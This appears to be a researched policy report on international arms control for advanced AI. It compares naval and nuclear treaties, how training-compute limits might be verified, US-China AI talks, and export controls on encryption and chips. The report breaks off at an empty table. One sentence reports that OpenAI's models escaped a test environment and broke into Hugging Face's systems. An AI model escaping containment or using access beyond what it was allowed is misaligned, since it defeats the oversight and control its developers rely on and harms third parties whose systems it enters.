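Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system will cause harm. They suspect it is too early for formal limits on military AI and suggest that governments first exchange information about their work to build confidence.

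A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would mostly bind countries that are nowhere near building superintelligence. Stigma would also have less effect than it had on landmines, because training happens in private and developers expect enormous rewards. The draft treaty therefore starts with an agreement between the United States and China. A smaller coalition without them could still have influence if it included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, because it could refuse to sell the essential chips, memory and manufacturing machines their companies supply. It would have to withstand pressure from both Washington and Beijing.

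Some campaigners have tried to bind the leading developers through a court order instead of a treaty. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

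If the plaintiffs won, the ban would cover several of the developers that matter most, and the court could punish disobedience. A treaty that binds only willing parties could do neither. The judge would first have to define the forbidden work precisely enough for the companies to know what to stop. The order would not bind developers in China, so only the American companies would have to stop.

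## How have rivals limited arms and checked each other?

An agreement restraining both American and Chinese AI developers would have to be a bargain between rivals. Rivals have seldom given up a major weapon altogether, but they have sometimes agreed to limit how many each has.

### Battleships by ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), finished or under construction, if the others made similar cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons,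 and with a few exceptions nobody could start a new one for ten years. The treaty also set a separate cap on aircraft carriers.

Japan's navy had wanted 70 percent of the American total, not 60. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be 50 percent larger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 43 percent larger than Japan's if Japan had 70 percent, and 67 percent larger if Japan had 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams, so Hughes knew that the Japanese government would accept 60 if he held out. Japan accepted, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific any further, which made an attack on Japan harder.

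The competition then moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit the number of cruisers, and the big navies were soon building them up to that size. A 1927 conference failed to cap the number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines and gave Japan slightly better ratios. Japanese nationalists still saw it as a humiliation, and one of them shot the prime minister who had accepted it.

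Outsiders could easily count ships, but they couldn't weigh them. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, well below their real weight. The treaties ended because Japan no longer wanted the limits, not because it cheated. In December 1934 it openly gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after 14 years. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens.

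### Satellites, then inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union began by limiting weapons they could count from space. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One restricted missile defences, and the other froze the number of long-range missile launchers, including 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers on land. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the two governments verified agreements of this type with satellites, and presumably spies, but without inspections.

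Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile, and their combined total of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

In 1983 satellites photographed one large violation, a radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade it. The Soviet government denied for years that the station broke the treaty, but admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the station.

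The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could miss many of these missiles because they travelled on trucks. American negotiators had asked for the right to inspect anywhere at short notice. When Moscow said it would agree, American agencies and arms companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right at their plants, and Washington settled for listed sites. Each country also kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

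The United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before risking them on long-range missiles, the weapons that mattered most, in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. Baker stresses this order because every strong system of nuclear verification grew out of a weaker one.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The governments exchanged lists twice a year, gave every missile an identification number and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose after covering the warheads, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The treaty's warhead totals were inexact because each bomber counted as one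 warhead, however many it could carry.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main checks | Where competition could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage of capital ships and carriers | Newspapers, attachés and spies | Cruisers and submarines |
| SALT, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections of listed sites and factory gates | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
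| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections and data from missile tests | Stored and short-range warheads |
| New START, in force 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads | Exchanged lists and up to 18 inspections a year | Stored and short-range warheads |

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. Russia refused them in 2022, and they never resumed. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two presidents used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

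Baker finds that the strongest verification systems, including those of the INF Treaty, START and New START, had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious cheating. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a violation that nobody discovered. Detecting a violation also does not always save a treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

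### Three inspections or seven

Inspection systems also need a rule for how much checking is enough. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on one when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The United States asked for about 20 visits a year in 1960 and lowered its request to seven by early 1963, partly because seismologists had learned to rule out more earthquakes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. He believed American negotiators had told his officials three or four would be enough, which the Americans denied.

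Scientists could not settle whether three or seven inspections a year were enough, because the answer depended partly on how much risk of exposure would deter a government from testing. In an invented example, five of a year's 50 suspicious tremors are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three visits would have a 28 percent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. The lower risk might deter a cautious government, but even the higher one might not deter a reckless government. President Kennedy also had to consider what two-thirds of the Senate would approve, and Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies.

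Daley draws on a history by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher to show how supporters and opponents of a test ban each used real uncertainty for their own purposes. A country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed this would be easy and treated any remaining risk of cheating as a reason to reject a ban. Supporters pointed out how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed, and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made legitimate technical points, but neither side's standard of "adequate" verification followed from them.

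The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them without inspections. Scientists kept working on how to detect underground tests. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that diplomats later wrote into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty has never come into force, but its network of about 300 sensor stations is operating.

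### Checking a limit on AI training

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without declaring the run and letting the other side monitor it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used the same figure as the level at which developers had to report to the government. Suppose too that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, after allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. Then 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and

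10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

A forbidden run takes about 29 days with 100,000 chips and almost eight years with 1,000. A small hidden stock of chips is therefore little use for breaking the rule, at least at first. But if inspectors came every 90 days, any site with more than about 32,000 chips could finish a forbidden run between visits.

The parties could combine several kinds of evidence, each of which would make up for weaknesses in the others.

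Under a chip inventory, manufacturers would register each advanced chip, and owners would report where it is and when they sell or scrap it. Inspectors could compare factory output with the register. The main weakness is that owners already hold many chips that no register covers.

Inspectors visiting a site could check a random sample of its listed chips instead of every one. If 1 percent were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the site listed 50,000 chips or 500,000. Inspectors would also see how the chips were connected, which affects how well they can work together on one training run.

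**Power data.** A chip of this kind uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 chips uses about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and would be very hard to hide from a satellite or a power company. A site with 10,000 chips uses 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. Electricity use shows how much computing a site does but not its purpose, since chips that answer customers' questions also use power.

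Data centres would keep tamper-evident logs of which chips worked together and for how long. In the arrangement Daley describes, a secretariat run jointly by both countries would compare these logs with the inventories and ask for access to a site if they did not match. The secretariat would have to add up the parts of any run that a developer had split between companies or countries, or stopped and restarted to stay below the limit.

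In **hardware attestation**, a chip would sign a record of its own work with a built-in secret key. In a 2023 scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which Baker takes as a starting point, chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short number that changes if the weights change. The developer later shows how training produced those weights, and inspectors rerun a few steps and compare the fingerprints. Inspectors could in principle confirm, without taking away the model, that the developer had followed the rule. An owner might tamper with the chips, so attestation would still require some site visits.

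*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, sorts verification options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based mechanisms. It cautions that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing with governments and companies.

Even if training could be measured perfectly, the same amount of it could produce more capable models over time. Barnett's lowest estimate was that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the time needed to train an equally capable model would shrink as follows.

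| When training starts | Operations needed | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years | 96 days | 10 days |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 322 days | 32 days | 3 days |

After one year, a developer could obey the limit and still build a model that would previously have needed three times the permitted computation. To hold capability steady, the governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Within two years, inspectors would also have to worry about a hidden stock of 1,000 chips. At Barnett's highest estimate, a factor of 60, after only one year those 1,000 chips could do the job in 48 days.

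A limit on training also doesn't cover the computation a finished model uses to solve harder problems by reasoning for longer. Limiting that computation too would mean monitoring ordinary commercial use of AI, much as a limit on launchers eventually led negotiators to count warheads. Daley therefore treats a large training run only as a warning sign, and expects the parties to revise what they monitor as the technology changes.

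### Could the checks survive rivalry?

Baker is optimistic if governments prepare. They would need to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without revealing secrets. They would also need to set up a small, incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers they could extend quickly when they wanted a stronger one. With those preparations, Baker expects the foreseeable difficulties to be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. For example, data centre locations are sensitive, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

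Baker takes the difficulties of verifying an agreement one at a time and finds a nuclear precedent for managing each. Daley warns that inspections expose secrets, that better analysis exposes more of them, and that domestic opponents can treat any remaining doubt as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. But Daley mainly argues that these problems interact, so easing one can make another worse. Protecting secrets, for example, leaves more doubt for opponents to exploit.

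The two agree more about what to do next than this suggests. Daley wants joint tests of what each monitoring method can detect and what secrets it reveals, in cycles much shorter than the seismologists' two decades. He also wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. The covers on warheads under New START similarly limited what inspectors could learn, hiding everything except the number of warheads. Limiting what inspectors learn about a data centre is harder, because even repeated confirmations that a laboratory had obeyed the rule, with no other detail, could reveal the pace of its experiments.

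Dodge and Hochberg think arms control for AI is pointless because China would cheat. They point to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, which other governments knew about and did not punish, and to the Soviet Union's poor record on arms treaties. In their view, China is behind in AI models and hardware, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it hurried to catch up. They also consider AI impossible to inspect, since the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inventory would not show the difference.

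The point about legal briefs is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, which need chips and power that inspectors can find. The Krasnoyarsk radar also shows that a secretive government can be caught cheating. Dodge and Hochberg have stronger evidence on smuggled chips and rented foreign computing power, because an inventory that omitted these would give false comfort. They are also right that catching a cheat achieves little if nobody responds. Daley wants the parties to agree on penalties in advance, such as more inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley also wants them to detect violations before training ends, because once a country has trained and copied the model, proof that it cheated comes too late to stop it.

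The worry about cheating assumes that each country would rather win the race than see both slow down. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues instead that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each. Even if that is right, a government that preferred mutual restraint might still race if it could not tell whether its rival was holding back. Baker adds that weak verification increases this risk by tempting a country to break the agreement first in case the other does.

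### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day it had more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help design their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Baker called for similar preparation three years earlier.

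The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 4 June, before that disclosure, Anthropic had itself called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. The statement is vague about what those checks would be and does not commit any company to accepting them.

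### Where US-China talks stand

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi agreed on new AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing a reason to be wary of the talks, the same one governments have for resisting inspectors.

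In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China set up a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which give the dialogue different names. The US calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls it the AI Dialogue. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

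The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the pledge more narrowly in the same interview, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, which leaves it unclear whether the pledge covers smaller operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. A rival would also struggle to check it, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer or a computer approved a strike.

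None of these agreements limits what either country may build or provides for inspections or declarations of training runs. The incident channel most resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, nine years before the SALT agreements. It could help in an emergency and give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information. But the two governments are still competing hard. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still to settle.

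## How well do export controls keep a technology from spreading?

Refusing to sell a technology achieves little if another country sells it instead, so supplier countries have tried since 1949 to agree on what none of them will sell.

### Shared lists and national licences

Today's four main supplier groups work in much the same way. Members agree by consensus on a list of sensitive goods. Each government then writes the list into its own law and decides for itself whether to license a sale. Members also tell each other about sales they have refused, so that a buyer turned away in one country cannot simply try the next. None of the groups has inspectors or can penalise a member that sells anyway.

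| Group | What prompted it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949 to 1994 | The Cold War | Arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial goods bound for communist countries |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | Nuclear material and equipment, and since 1992 related dual-use goods |
| Australia Group, from 1985 | Iraq's gas attacks on Iran | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons |
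| Missile Technology Control Regime, from 1987 | The spread of ballistic missiles | Missiles, drones and their parts, with the strictest rules for those that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, from 1996 | The end of CoCom | Conventional arms and dual-use goods |

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the strictest export-control regime. The United States and its allies used it to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. Even so, in the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after describing them to Japanese officials as a simpler model.

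Wassenaar is looser. It includes Russia, names no target country, and does not let members veto one another's sales. They can veto changes to the control list, and Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has done so to block updates. When the United States wanted to keep advanced chipmaking machines from China, it negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands rather than through Wassenaar.

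Suppliers can stop a project if they control something it needs. Around 1990, Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned the Condor II, a missile they were developing together, after European companies withdrew and money ran short. But North Korea, which never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan.

### A smuggler and an exemption

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year to tighten the conditions on nuclear sales. They were too late to stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. In 1975 he went home with designs for Urenco's centrifuges and the names of companies that made the parts.

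Pakistan bought many of those parts in Europe. Its buyers looked for components that the control lists did not quite describe, or for the machine tools to make them. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya, and the network shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American and British intelligence officers, not licensing officials, uncovered the trade, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. That April the United Nations Security Council required every country to have export controls.

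Members of a supplier group can also decide to exempt a buyer from their rules. Since 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had refused to sell reactors or fuel to any country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state, unless it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India could not meet that condition without opening its weapons programme to inspection. The United States wanted India as a strategic partner and a customer, and in September 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India. In return India placed 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards and kept the other eight for any use it chose. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected but gave way under heavy American pressure. China soon agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an old contract covered them.

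### The encryption dispute

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the United States classified most encryption software as a munition and required exporters to get a licence from the State Department, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In practice, companies could export mass-market software only if its keys were short, usually 40 bits.

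A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key, used in the American version of the Netscape web browser, has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many. In January 1997 a Berkeley graduate student used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free, strong encryption program. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The export rules restricted software but not books, so in 1997 supporters took the printed source code of a newer version to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages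 and rebuilt the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. She then struck down the licensing system as a prior restraint, because officials could block publication without a firm deadline or court review.

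An appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999, but that ruling set no lasting precedent. The full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

The rules changed in two main steps. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Customers had little interest in software that the American government could unlock. In July 1998 a civil-liberties group broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In January 2000 the government allowed companies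 to export encryption of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. People who published source code for free only had to notify the government.

Because of U.S. export controls, foreign users of American browsers had weak encryption for most of the 1990s unless they looked for something better. The controls also left a flaw behind. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

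### Why control failed, and whether the reasons apply to AI

Four things worked against the encryption controls, and they affect chips and weights differently.

| Pressure on the control | Encryption in the 1990s | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign supply | By 1999, researchers had counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries | Few makers, though Chinese ones are growing | Chinese developers publish models that trail the best by months |
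| Easy copying | Anyone could copy a program | A copy needs an advanced factory | Anyone who obtains the files can copy them |
| Commercial need | Banks and online shops needed strong encryption everywhere | Chipmakers lose sales | Developers can sell hosted access and keep the weights |
| Free speech | Judges were inclined to protect source code | No serious claim | Untested in court |

Encryption software was so easy to copy that the export controls failed almost at once, but the government kept them for almost nine years after PGP appeared. Commercial need probably did more than easy copying to change the law. American companies were losing sales to foreign ones, online trade was growing fast, and many members of Congress supported a bill to lift the controls. The courts added pressure but did not force the change, since the White House announced the final relaxation in September 1999,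 while the Bernstein case was still undecided.

Encryption is a poor precedent for closed models because software companies in the 1990s wanted to ship strong encryption to everyone, whereas a developer that sells hosted access has its own reasons to guard the weights. It is a much closer match for open-weight models, whose developers want people to copy the weights. The free-speech argument against export controls might be weaker for weights, though. The judges in Bernstein emphasized that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and nobody reads billions of numbers that way.

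Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, finds that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. Some arithmetic shows why. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying them takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

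A developer could slow a thief down by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. But the limit doesn't apply once a copy has left the developer's network, so copying it from there again takes 13 minutes.

Chips have to be manufactured, shipped and powered. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that in May 2025 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports of smuggling by pointing out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Each system holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kilowatts, so a buyer who wanted 10,000 chips would need 139 systems, which together would weigh up to 280 tonnes and draw about 17 megawatts.

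### American chip controls since 2022

The main American controls date from 7 October 2022. They apply to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences. BIS also claims authority over many chips made abroad because foreign factories use American technology to make them. This lets the United States restrict foreign companies' sales without waiting for a group like Wassenaar to agree.

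Nvidia responded to the export controls by designing chips that only just complied with them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia made versions for China of its two best chips by cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its language model.

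In October 2023 BIS closed that gap with a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The new rule set its main limit at 4,800, with a lower limit of 2,400 for many weaker chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370.

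In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to most of the world. The United States and 18 close partners would have been able to buy chips freely. Most other countries would have had a limited allowance, and BIS would normally have refused sales to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also created the first American export control on model weights, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. A developer would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to a foreign data centre, but not to publish them openly. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises the rule in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

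Companies and allied governments protested the rule. In May 2025, days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the entry for model weights. The United States therefore no longer controls weights as a class of goods, although it restricted two Anthropic models by a separate order in June 2026.

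### Selling to China again

The Trump administration tightened controls on chip sales to China in 2025, then loosened them. In April it required a licence for the H20. In August it approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds, and in December Trump agreed to allow the H200, a much more powerful chip, for 25 percent. The Congressional Research Service cites former officials who object to trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. It also says such payments might violate the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

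Since 15 January 2026, BIS has judged applications to sell H200s to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, guard against unauthorised remote use, and certify that American customers have enough chips. The policy does not cover more advanced chips.

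*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July, with the American and Chinese governments scrutinising them. Beijing was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August. Each company's American licence allowed up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

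Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. Colette Kress, the company's interim head, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

### Smuggling and renting

Smugglers have moved chips in large numbers despite the weight of the hardware. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the trade. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips.

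Nvidia's accounts show how hard it is to track chips after they are sold. In its 2025 financial year, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of its revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 percent. Customers can have ordinary reasons for paying through Singapore, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but it makes the billing location a poor guide to where a chip ends up. Under American law, an exporter's liability also depends mostly on what it knew, which gives exporters a reason not to ask too many questions.

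In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He described new software for detecting smuggled chips but conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Chinese companies have also used restricted chips without importing them. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence just as their parent does. The issue, according to Quartz (2026), was whether Chinese AI companies had been buying advanced chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. A company could still rent computing power from another company's data centre. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies such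 access. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

The November 2026 rule covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That equals about 760 H200s, which would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large customer's computing among several buildings. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected operators, though it would have trouble combining them for one large run. Data centres that already serve such customers above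 the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

### Delay or stimulus?

Supporters argue that the controls slow China down. *Export Control Loopholes* (McGuire 2025), testimony by a former White House official, calls them one of America's most powerful tools in its competition with China. Critics reply that the controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese suppliers, who then improve faster. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Whitney 2024) finds that the controls sped up Chinese efforts to design products without American technology.

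The evidence for delay is strongest in manufacturing. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* concludes that the Dutch refusal to sell China the most advanced machines for printing circuits should, in principle, keep China from making the two newest generations of chips. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and production has probably grown since. Still, the American licences for ByteDance and Tencent alone allowed them about 200,000 H200s.

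Chinese suppliers have gained customers too. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and by August 2026 James said Chinese chips had cornered the market. But some of that growth has causes other than export controls. China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls. BIS also believes that Huawei developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of American controls. If so, part of Huawei's progress came from evading the rules. Market share is also a poor measure of a Chinese chip's quality while both governments restrict the alternative.

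Chinese companies spent $2.4 billion on licensed Nvidia chips in a single quarter, and others have paid smugglers and rented computing power abroad, which suggests that domestic chips are not yet good or plentiful enough. The controls have therefore probably deprived China of a good deal of computing power. Judging by hacking ability, they have delayed its models much less. Britain's AI Security Institute found the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind closed models on that measure.

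Lifting the controls might not reverse the stimulus they gave Chinese chipmakers. When the United States offered the H200, the Chinese government rationed it, which weakens the usual argument that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American ones.

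## What has been done about states that refused?

Export controls did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. When a government has seemed determined to get a forbidden weapon, other governments have bargained with it, cut off its trade, sabotaged its equipment or bombed its facilities. They tried different combinations of these measures against Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran.

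| Country | What others demanded | What they offered | Who checked | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
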